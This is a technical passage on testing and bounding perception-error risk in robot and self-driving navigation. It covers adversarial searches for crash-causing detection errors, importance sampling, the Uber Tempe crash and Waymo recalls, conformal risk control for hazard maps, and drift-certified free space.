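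A poor error model can be almost as misleading as perfect perception. In another test, the car followed a vehicle that suddenly changed lanes and revealed a parked car. The car braked as hard as it could with both the real detector and the error model, but with perfect perception it used at most 9% of its braking power. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a simpler model that adds random errors to each object's position and speed but never removes an object. With this model, the car used at most 38% of its braking power and did not make an emergency stop.

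A model that stands in for a real detector must match which objects the detector misses, as well as how many. Another simple model found only 24% of the objects in the test data, while the real detector found 48%. Even so, the car used only 52% of its braking power with this model, presumably because the model often detected the parked car when the real detector did not.

The timing of errors also matters. In the highway tests, cars began to collide when gaps exceeded 0.4 seconds, and a model that draws its errors independently for each frame would seldom produce gaps that long.

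An error model for occupancy maps could work the same way, by turning the true map into a typical predicted one. The engineer should still repeat some of the runs with the real network. If the policy crashes more often with the real network, the error model leaves out errors that cause crashes.

### True maps for physical tests

In a physical test, someone has to measure the true map. An engineer can scan the site with a laser scanner from many positions and add by hand whatever the scanner misses, such as glass doors and cables. A simpler method is to build a course from objects placed at measured positions. Either way, it helps to check the layout again after the test in case something has moved.

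The robot's position also needs an independent measurement, for example from fixed cameras that track markers on its body. If the engineer uses the robot's own position estimate to place it on the true map, the position error affects both runs, so comparing them doesn't show the error's effect.

Dong and colleagues had no measured true map when they tested their robot in a pool. They compared its predictions with sonar readings and checked its routes against the known layout. The planner's obstacle map also came from the sonar, so the pool runs do not test whether the predicted map is good enough to prevent collisions.

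Physical tests need clear rules for counting collisions. *PixelNav* (2025) counts a collision as direct if the camera can see the obstacle at the moment of contact, and as indirect if it cannot. An indirect collision can happen when the robot starts to steer around an obstacle, loses sight of it, and then clips it with its base. If an operator stops the robot just before contact, the engineer should count that as a failure too. Otherwise, a careful operator will make the policy look safer than it is.

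Even a few physical runs can show how far a simulated crash rate is from the real one. Lee and colleagues ran the NoMaD policy, trained on their simulated recordings, on a wheeled robot in an office and a house. In 20 runs, the robot collided about 196 times per kilometre, more than six times the policy's rate in the simulated test scenes.

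## Searching for rare map errors that cause crashes

Random tests can miss failures that become common once many robots are in service. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 random test runs without a crash. The robotaxi company Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). At that volume, one crash per 100,000 trips would mean about five crashes a week.

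Random tests also produce few failures that involve the map. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) describes 1,000 test runs in which reinforcement-learning policies searched indoor scenes for an object. When the researchers examined the failures by hand, they traced 68 to the object detector, 17 to robots getting stuck in narrow spaces, and 2 to map errors. These were failures to complete the task, not crashes.

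An engineer can instead start from a large error that makes the robot crash, then keep shrinking it as long as the robot still crashes. This takes far fewer runs, and the resulting errors look more like those a real network makes.

### Shrinking a harmful error

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, built such a search for self-driving cars in the CARLA simulator. They looked for errors that score well on ordinary perception metrics but still cause a crash:

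$$\max_{e}\; m(e) \quad \text{such that} \quad r(e) < 0.$$

Here $e$ is the full list of perception errors during a run, $m$ is the perception score, which is 1 when there are no errors, and $r$ is negative if the run breaks a driving rule, such as avoiding collisions. At each moment, the errors can remove a nearby vehicle from what the car perceives, shift it or rotate it. They cannot add a vehicle, so the search does not cover false alarms.

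The search has four steps:

1. Drive the scene without perception errors and record how the other vehicles move.
2. Remove one vehicle from the car's perception for the whole run and see whether the car crashes. Repeat this for every vehicle.
3. For each vehicle whose removal causes a crash, shorten the gap by repeated halving. Find the latest moment at which the gap can begin and then the earliest at which it can end, with the car still crashing.
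4. Restore some of the missing detections at random and add small position and heading errors. Keep a change if it raises the perception score and the car still crashes.

A 200-frame episode has 20,100 possible gaps, but finding the two ends by halving takes only about 16 runs. The method assumes that a longer gap is at least as harmful as a shorter one within it. This is usually reasonable, but a shorter gap can be worse if it makes the car brake late and hit something it would have cleared by not braking at all.

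Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners, neither of which used reinforcement learning. One optimises the car's trajectory, and the other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Both received objects from a tracker, which combines detections over time and keeps an object for up to a second after last detecting it.

Before the search, the researchers trained a model to imitate the errors of a real detector, BEVFusion, and adjusted the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of these errors per scene. Even if the system had not been adjusted to pass these samples, 100 runs without a collision would only show that the crash rate is below about 3%.

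The search found crashes in all five scenes. The table shows how many detections were missing after the halving step and after the random changes, when the search used a score that penalises long gaps:

| Scene | Missing after halving | Missing after random changes | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Following a vehicle at constant speed** | 172 | 63 of 473 | 55 cm |
| **Following a vehicle that overtakes** | 69 | 35 of 709 | 5 cm |
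| **Overtaking a parked vehicle** | 63 | 2 of 341 | 21 cm |
| **Turning right into traffic** | 70 | 6 of 813 | 14 cm |
| **Turning left across traffic** | 48 | 1 of 384 | 12 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 cm were enough to cause a crash. The errors were concentrated when the car was close to the other vehicle, so they were probably larger than average then. In some runs, the search also shifted a vehicle's apparent position over successive steps, which misled the tracker. An engineer could use these results to improve the tracker or the planner, regardless of how likely that exact error is.

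Most of these errors scored better than 99% of BEVFusion's results on recorded drives. The comparison probably makes these errors look better than they should, because the simulated errors include no false alarms and leave every vehicle's size and speed correct. But the result is consistent with the earlier example of the missed doorway.

### Plausible errors can still be rare

Sadeghi and colleagues also searched for the crash-causing errors that were most likely under their error model. In four of the five scenes, the likelihood of these errors was in the 99th percentile of values for the detector's real output. Yet 100 random samples in each scene had produced no crash.

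These results are compatible because the likelihood of one sequence of errors differs from the total probability of all sequences that cause a crash. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of finding an object in each frame, independently of the other frames. Over 100 frames, the most likely sequence is 100 detections, but its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A sequence can therefore be more likely than almost any other and still hardly ever occur.

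To find out how specific the harmful errors were, the researchers changed them at random. As the changes grew, the share of runs that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. Each harmful error is therefore similar to many harmless ones. But there may be many harmful errors, and nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities. The researchers conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability is above or below a given safety limit.

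Their error model also draws each frame's errors separately, so it may produce fewer long gaps than a real detector does.

### Estimating the probability

Importance sampling makes harmful errors more common in simulation, then corrects for having done so. If $P(e)$ is the probability of the errors $e$ under the normal error model and $Q(e)$ is their probability under the altered one, the estimated crash probability after $n$ runs of the altered model is

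$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{runs with a crash}} \frac{P(e)}{Q(e)}.$$

Suppose a robot hits a post only if its network misses the post in four particular frames, and the network has an independent 5% chance of missing it in each one. The crash probability is then $0.05^4$, or 1 in 160,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no crash.

Now the engineer raises the miss probability to 50% in each of the four frames. The robot crashes in one run in 16, or about 62 times in 1,000 runs. Each crash is $(0.05/0.5)^4 = 0.0001$ times as likely under the normal model, so it counts as 0.0001 of a crash. The estimated crash probability is $62 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$, or about 1 in 161,000. The standard error is about 12% of the estimate, and ordinary random testing would need nearly 11 million runs to match that precision.

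A search can show which errors importance sampling should make more common. Sadeghi and colleagues cite two uses of importance sampling. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated the probability of a collision during emergency braking in CARLA, and Uesato and colleagues estimated how often reinforcement-learning agents fail.

The method can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the whole map shifts once in 10,000 runs and the robot hits a wall. If the altered model does not make such shifts more common, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will include none. The engineer would then estimate a crash rate about 17 times too low, and nothing in the results would indicate a problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by first searching for several kinds of failure, then making each more common in some of the runs.

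An error in the normal model distorts the estimate even more. If the network has a 5% chance of missing the post in the first frame, and after each miss an 80% chance of missing it again in the next of the three remaining frames, the true crash probability is $0.05 \times 0.8^3$, or 2.6%. That is about 4,100 times the estimate, and more runs of the same model would not reveal the difference.

### Searching for the weaknesses of a learned policy

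The search needs only a simulator and a way to change what the planner receives, so it can also test a reinforcement-learning policy that uses a predicted map. The engineer can remove groups of hazard cells from the map, shorten the time they are missing, and then restore cells or shift edges as long as the robot still crashes. The search should also add false obstacles, since these can send the robot towards a missed hazard. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the engineer should repeat each candidate error with several random seeds, because a single crash may be due to chance.

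A new search is necessary whenever the policy changes, because different agents can have different weaknesses. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looks for kinds of environment in which a given navigation agent does badly, and generates more of them for training. For one reinforcement-learning policy, the main weakness was related to how visible the target was, with a 28.5-percentage-point gap in success rate. For an agent based on Google's Gemini model, it was related to how much of the path was out of sight, with a gap of 37.6 points.

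Further training the reinforcement-learning policy on environments that targeted its weaknesses raised its success rate from 82.1% to 85.6%. Training on random environments, or on ones chosen only because they were hard, made little difference. In a second set of buildings, targeted training raised the success rate from 69.2% to 73.4%, while training on hard environments resulted in 69.0%. Success here means completing the task, so these results don't show that the agent collided less often.

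### Deliberate interference with sensors

An attacker can cause map errors by interfering with a sensor so that it misses a real obstacle or registers one that does not exist. Sadeghi and colleagues cite work on camouflage patterns that hide vehicles from detectors. The simulated laser-scanner attacks described earlier also hid a vehicle.

A crash rate estimated from random errors does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst moment. The most finely tuned errors from the search would be hard to reproduce outside a simulator, because small random changes often make them harmless. Hiding a whole vehicle for long enough requires less precision, and doing so was enough to cause a crash in all five of Sadeghi and colleagues' scenes.

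Their tracker's one-second memory covers short gaps in detection, but the search still found crashes by combining a few missed detections with position errors. Using different kinds of sensor should also help, because interference with a laser scanner leaves a radar's readings unchanged. If the map marks a place as occupied when either sensor detects something, an attacker has to fool both to hide an obstacle. But the attacker then has to fool only one to create a false obstacle and make the vehicle brake, which can be dangerous in fast traffic.

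### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Records of road incidents show how hazard estimates fail in real driving. As far as is publicly known, none of the vehicles described here used a reinforcement-learning policy on a predicted map, so the records do not show how often such policies fail.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

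| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Standing still |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Standing still |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still or along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Standing still |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
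| **1.5** | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software predicted her path wrongly. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

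Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, so it began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before hitting the woman at 39 mph. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at her phone.

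The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop. This car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left enough room to stop. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. The company also put a second operator in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

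### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall filings to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe several other failures. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, and most give little technical detail.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later, so the two runs were not independent. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. Waymo updated the software in 444 vehicles.

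In other cases, the software detected something but underestimated the danger. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge in front of it; perception gave the pole a low "damage score"; the pole was in the car's path; and nothing else nearby was an object the car would avoid. Waymo changed the software and the map in 672 vehicles. Random tests would rarely combine all four conditions, but a search could vary them together.

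In its 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo did not separate errors in detecting the barriers from errors in responding to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 7 collisions that the agency identified and 9 more that Waymo reported, none with injuries. It doesn't state what level of danger the software had assigned to the barriers. Waymo fixed the fault with software updates, which it says made such collisions much less likely.

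A car can also recognise a hazard and respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). WPXI reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later. While Waymo worked on a final repair, its first remedy for its 3,791 vehicles used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how they judge water.

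In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. In May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detects a possible one.

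AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's account of a later filing, lists 11 more incidents in closed lanes after the update, between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the US while it worked on another remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

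A second November recall involved a memory failure similar to the one in Tempe. A Waymo car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a related problem in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Replaying the original incident is therefore a weak test of a repair. An engineer should also search for failures in similar situations, for example by varying how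 long the bus is out of view and where the other vehicles are.

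## Setting a limit on missed hazards

Searches and recalls reveal map errors one at a time. An engineer can also make the whole map more cautious until the amount of hazard it misses stays below a chosen limit. Conformal prediction does this statistically, using places where the true layout is known to choose a threshold or safety margin. A geometric method handles errors in the robot's position by removing free space from the map as those errors build up.

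### Choosing the threshold

The threshold rule that Bethell and colleagues applied to their crater and water maps comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs $N$ images that the network did not train on, with the true hazards marked. The miss rate of an image is the share of its hazard pixels that the map shows as free. The engineer lowers the threshold, so that the map marks more and more pixels as hazardous, and stops as soon as

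$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,\bar m + \frac{1}{N+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average miss rate over the $N$ images and $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. The expected miss rate on a new image is then at most $\alpha$.

With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the condition is $0.99\,\bar m + 0.01 \le 0.10$, so the average miss rate on the 99 images must be at most 9.09%. The margin below 10% allows for the new image. Even if the map missed every hazard pixel in that image, the average over all 100 images would be $(99 \times 9.09\% + 100\%)/100$, or 10%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one, so its expected miss rate is no higher than that average. The proof also requires that the miss rate never rises as the threshold falls, which is true here because a lower threshold only adds marked pixels.

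The rule needs more images when the limit is lower. A limit of 10% requires at least nine images, and with only nine, the map must miss no hazards in any of them. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images. If no threshold meets the condition, the rule marks every pixel as hazardous.

When there are enough calibration images, the rule's expected miss rate is not far below the limit. Under mild conditions, it is at least $\alpha - 2/(N+1)$, which is 8% in the example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on medical images of growths in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an engineer who has only one set may get a miss rate above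 it.

### What a pixel limit permits

A limit of 10% on the average miss rate allows a map that misses every hazard in one image out of ten, as long as it misses nothing in the others. It also allows a map that shows a large pond in every image but none of the posts around it, because the posts cover so few pixels.

Images without hazards loosen the limit further. Bethell and colleagues reasonably give such an image a miss rate of zero, since it contains nothing to miss. But if half of the calibration images contain no crater, a limit of 10% allows an average miss rate of nearly 20% on the rest.

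The limit also does not directly show whether a path is safe, because a policy that looks for a short route may go through the few hazard pixels that the map misses, just as it may go through gaps in a mapped wall.

Bethell and colleagues also don't state the $\alpha$ they used in the COPPOL experiment, so it is hard to tell which limit applied. With this threshold rule, their maps missed about 57% of crater pixels and 1.3% of water pixels. The miss rate would have been within a 10% limit for water but far above it for craters. A single limit for both datasets would normally have led to similar miss rates, because the rule stops lowering the threshold once the condition holds. Perhaps the limits differed, or the crater images used for testing were unlike those used for calibration. The published coverage may also have been calculated with a different treatment of images without hazards from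 the one in the rule. Engineers who use this method should publish $\alpha$ next to the measured miss rate so that readers can compare the two.

An engineer can make the limit stricter by changing what it counts. The miss rate could be the share of whole craters that the map misses, or it could be 1 if the map misses any part of any hazard and 0 otherwise. The rule still works with either definition, because marking more pixels as hazardous can't raise the miss rate.

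Limiting crashes is harder than limiting missed hazards, because a more cautious map can cause a crash if a new false alarm sends the robot towards a missed hazard. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when more caution can increase the loss, the rule can fail almost completely, whatever limit the engineer chooses. They suggest running the policy at every threshold in each calibration place and scoring each threshold by the worst result at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the limit, but if caution often causes crashes, the rule may mark nearly everything as a hazard.

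Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* gives guarantees for losses that can rise and fall, and for systems with several adjustable settings. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that with $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds the limit by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration places, this expression is about 0.07, which is too large to be useful for a target crash rate of 1%. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 46,000 places, each with a run at every threshold.

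### When the policy chooses where to look

All these limits require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but a new photograph taken at dusk is not exchangeable with calibration photographs taken at noon.

A policy can break this condition by choosing where the robot goes. Suppose an engineer calibrates the map on camera images recorded along a policy's routes. The calibrated map changes those routes, as the enlarged boxes did in the room with chairs, so the old images are no longer a fair sample of what the camera will record. Bethell and colleagues avoid this problem because their satellite images are taken before the rover moves. However, the limit covers only the average over all the hazard pixels in an image, and their policy still chooses which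 pixels to cross, so the share of hazards missed along the rover's route can exceed the limit.

Choosing between policies causes a similar problem. If an engineer estimates the crash risk of 50 policies from one dataset and picks the fastest that looks safe, they are more likely to pick a policy whose risk the data understate. This is the optimizer's curse applied to risks instead of travel times. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, note that using conformal sets to select a policy invalidates the sets' guarantee, and they apply the limit to the policy itself.

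The method starts from a policy known to be safe and a record of its actions and any violations. To estimate the risk of a new policy, it weights each recorded action by how many times as often the new policy would choose it as the safe one. If the new policy would take a certain doorway nine times as often, a crash recorded there counts nine times. The method caps this ratio, at first so tightly that the robot acts almost like the safe policy. It then raises the cap while the estimated risk, plus a margin for the limited data, stays within the tolerance.

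Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on robots. The basic form of the problem assumes that each new situation comes from a fixed distribution, whatever the policy did before. But a robot's next view depends on its last move, so an engineer would probably have to treat a whole run as one action and multiply the ratios for its individual steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 100 moves in a recorded run, that run gets a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. A few such runs could dominate the estimate, so the method would have to keep the new policy very close to the old one.

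### Calibrating over whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues made their margin independent of the policy by requiring it to work from everywhere the robot might stand. They generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and used the same 2,000 robot positions for calibration and planning. They calculated one margin per room, the smallest that, when added to every side of the detected boxes, would cover all the visible chairs from every position.

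Dixit and colleagues then sorted the 400 numbers and chose one large enough for most rooms. The 341st smallest would leave at most 15% of new rooms uncovered on average over possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set could leave more. They wanted 99% confidence that their own set would leave at most 15% uncovered, which requires a larger margin, about the 357th smallest number.

A margin of 73 cm on every side closes any gap between two chairs that is narrower than about 1.5 metres. Some of the real test layouts had passages about 1.8 metres wide, which left the robot about 40 cm of free space. To reopen closed gaps, the software keeps a place marked as occupied only if every view so far has marked it. This is safe in a covered room, because the enlarged boxes from any position contain all the chairs visible from there, but in an uncovered room a single bad view can permanently erase part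 of a chair.

The calibration counts only chairs that are visible from a given position. For hidden chairs, Dixit and colleagues used the planner of Janson and colleagues, which keeps the robot out of states where a collision is inevitable. When the goal is out of sight, the robot heads for a point on the edge of the known free space and plans again from there.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, which puts the 95% upper limit on its collision rate at about 3%. It reached the goal slightly less often than robots with less cautious maps. Dixit and colleagues also changed how strongly the planner favoured getting close to the goal:

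| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | Collisions | Rooms with obstacles shown as free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Based on average errors** | 1 | 14% | 54% |
| **Based on average errors** | 10 | 2% | 64% |
| **Based on whole rooms** | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Based on whole rooms** | 10 | 0% | 2% |

With the margin based on average errors, the collision rate depended heavily on a planner setting unrelated to perception. A reinforcement-learning policy's choice of actions changes throughout training, so a margin that tolerates such changes is especially useful. The policy would still need a filter that rejects any move out of the known free space, because calibration makes the map reliable but doesn't prevent the policy from choosing such moves.

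The real quadruped's 90% safety rate is consistent with the 85% target but doesn't confirm it, because with only 30 layouts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also held up to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms held at most five, so the two sets were not strictly exchangeable.

Using calibration data for training can make the robot reach its goal less often. Dixit and colleagues divided the 400 rooms between training to improve the detector and calibrating it. With an even split, the margin was 64 cm and the robot reached its goal in 94% of simulated rooms. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 93 cm and the success rate fell to 76%, because a smaller calibration set requires a more cautious margin.

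The same procedure can work on an occupancy map, with the threshold in place of the margin. For each calibration room, the engineer finds the highest threshold at which the marked space contains every visible obstacle from every position. But if the network confidently misses one obstacle, the threshold for that room has to drop close to zero, and most of the room is then marked as an obstacle.

### Maps that label what they show

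A robot may need to keep farther from some objects than from others. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that had to stay at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. If its map labels a person as a tree, the robot can come much too close even though the map shows an obstacle there.

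Their map stores a probability for each label in each cell. In 50 calibration environments, they sent the robot along ten random paths and recorded the lowest probability that the map gave to a correct label in any cell at any time. They then set a threshold low enough to include every correct label in the chosen share of environments. In a new environment, the robot treats every label above the threshold as possible and keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. If these distances block every route, the robot explores until it can rule some labels out. A*, a standard search algorithm, plans the path without reinforcement learning.

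Under its assumptions, the method has at least the chosen probability of completing a mission, which means reaching the goal while keeping every required distance. The robot must know its exact position, have a sensor that covers all directions and get a reading from every occupied cell in range. Exploration must also eventually open a route if none exists at first. The simulated robot did not meet all of these conditions because its camera covered only 90°.

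Sundarsingh and colleagues compared their method with a planner that takes the map's probabilities at face value and with one that uses only the most likely label. These are the results in 61 new environments:

| Method | Target | Correct label always included | Missions completed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| **Calibrated** | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
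| **Calibrated** | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| **Map's own probabilities** | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| **Map's own probabilities** | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| **Map's own probabilities** | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| **Most likely label** | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The map's own probabilities were badly calibrated. With a target of 95%, they kept the correct labels throughout in only 58% of environments. The calibrated maps came close to their targets. They reached 93.4% for the 95% target, a gap that chance could easily explain with 61 environments. Missions succeeded more often than maps did because a path passes only some of the wrongly labelled cells. Most of the baselines' failures involved partly hidden objects, such as a person behind trees whom the map labelled as a tree.

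Caution made the paths longer. With a target of 95%, the robot drove 53% farther than when it relied on the most likely label. At that target, it completed 98.4% of missions with calibrated probabilities and 93.3% with uncalibrated ones. That is a difference of only about three missions, so the benefit of calibration is much clearer at the lower targets.

The method worked less well in environments unlike those used for calibration. When the researchers changed the number and positions of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, the share of fully correct maps fell from 90% to 80%, below the 90% target. The share of missions completed fell from 96.7% to 93.4%, still above the target. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light.

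They also drove a real robot with targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, using the same calibration data. Its path grew from 24.4 to 25.8 metres, but they report no success rates for these runs. By the usual conformal rule, a target of 99% needs at least 99 calibration environments, so 50 are too few.

### Drift when writing and reading the map

The guarantees of both Dixit's and Sundarsingh's methods assume that the robot's estimated position is correct. An error in that estimate matters both when the software updates the map and when it reads it. When the robot detects a post 2 metres ahead, the software uses the estimated position to choose the post's cell and marks the cells in between as free. Later, it uses the new estimate to look up whether the ground beside the robot is free. If the estimate was 10 cm too far left when the robot detected the post and is now 40 cm too far left, the post appears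 30 cm from its true place relative to the robot. Error common to both moments cancels, so recent observations are usually reliable, but old ones often aren't. Heading errors displace distant objects more than near ones.

The correction that Agrawal and colleagues developed takes away free space as this error builds up. One version of their map stores, for every point $p$, the distance $d(p)$ to the nearest obstacle. After each camera frame, the software works out how far the latest error in the robot's movement could have displaced that point, and subtracts this distance $r(p)$:

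$$d_{\text{new}}(p) = d_{\text{old}}(p) - r(p).$$

The software marks a point as unknown when its distance falls below zero, then adds any free space visible in the new frame. Another version stores the free space as overlapping blocks with flat faces, called safe flight corridors, and moves each face inwards by the largest possible error at its corners.

Subtracting $r$ at every frame shrinks the free space quickly. If $r$ is 1 mm and the camera takes 30 frames a second, every edge of the free space moves inwards by 3 cm a second. A passage 1.2 metres wide disappears after 20 seconds unless the robot looks at it again. Independent random errors of 1 mm would typically add up to only about 2.4 cm in that time, because they partly cancel. The method subtracts much more because it allows for every error pointing in the worst direction.

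Agrawal and colleagues argue for shrinking the free space rather than growing the obstacles, because obstacles that grew with the accumulated error could eventually fill the whole map. When free space shrinks, the area it loses becomes unknown, and the robot can look at it again.

They tested both versions in eight simulated rooms and offices, with about 67 seconds of camera movement in each. For comparison, they also tested uncorrected maps and simple rules that forget old or distant parts of the map. The free volume is for one of the offices:

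| Map | Obstacle points wrongly shown as free | Free volume |
|---|---|---|
| **Corridors, uncorrected** | 6.85–19.17% | 34.8 m³ |
| **Corridors, last two seconds only** | 0.02–0.92% | 6.7 m³ |
| **Corridors, certified** | 0.0002–0.0047% | 5.7 m³ |
| **Distances, uncorrected** | 35.31–62.03% | 46.1 m³ |
| **Distances, within 3 metres only** | 4.66–34.39% | 39.5 m³ |
| **Distances, certified** | 0.01–2.43% | 10.7 m³ |

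The certified corridors almost eliminated the false free space, but also removed 84% of the claimed volume, some of which was never free. Forgetting everything older than two seconds achieved most of the same benefit and kept slightly more space. With that rule, obstacles reached at most 22 mm into the claimed free space, compared with 2 mm for the certified corridors and 191 mm for the uncorrected ones. A robot that already keeps 5 cm away from obstacles might do just as well with the two-second rule. But certification adapts to the size of the drift, while two seconds is a guess that could be too long for a robot with a worse position estimate.

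Obstacles reached up to 14 cm into the space that the certified distance maps marked as free. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this happened because the data were inconsistent around plant leaves and thin table and chair legs. The maps' 2 cm cells also limit their precision.

The real rover used the distance version. With the uncorrected map, it had hit an obstacle while reversing through a tunnel it had mapped earlier. With the certified map, the tunnel's free space had shrunk by the time the rover came back, and the safety filter stopped it 15 cm before an obstacle. This matches the stopping distance the researchers had tuned the filter for without drift. The rover did not get back through the tunnel, but the filter still let it turn on the spot to look at the area again.

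The certified map can still extend beyond the camera's current view. In a room of about 40 by 20 metres, the farthest point certified as free was typically about 12 metres from the rover, although the software used camera depth only out to 8 metres. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the robot keep both maps, planning its route on the uncorrected one and checking for collisions on the certified one. The robot can then still plan a long route even after it has lost the certainty needed to drive it.

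### What the correction assumes

The proof requires the true movement error in each frame to stay within the bound used to shrink the free space. Agrawal and colleagues model the error as normally distributed and cut off the tails. They state a 97% chance of staying within the bound when the error covariance is multiplied by 2. This appears to be a mistake, because for three-dimensional normal errors a factor of 2 gives about 43%, and reaching 97% requires a factor of about 9. Even at 97%, the error would exceed the bound in about 60 of 2,000 frames. The map usually stays correct anyway, because the software shrinks the free space more than necessary in most other frames.

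The rover's position software also reported only the total error since the start, not the error between successive frames, so the researchers estimated the frame-to-frame error by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between successive total errors. In one dimension, a correlation of 0.999 would make the estimated error about three times smaller, and the free space would shrink about three times more slowly. Anyone who copies the method should measure this error on their own robot, since it affects how fast old routes disappear.

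Finally, the obstacles must stay still, and the camera must detect every obstacle in view. It can miss blank walls, just as it misses glass.

### Comparing the limits

The limits differ in the errors they cover and in how many routes they block:

| Method | Error covered | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel miss rate** | Average share of hazard pixels missed | New images resemble the calibration images | About three quarters of the pixels marked as crater were safe ground |
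| **Whole-room margin** | Visible obstacles outside their boxes | New rooms resemble the calibration rooms; known position; still obstacles | Gaps under about 1.5 m close until the robot gets a better view |
| **Sets of possible labels** | Wrong labels anywhere on the map | New environments resemble the calibration ones; known position; a reading from every visible object | Paths up to 53% longer |
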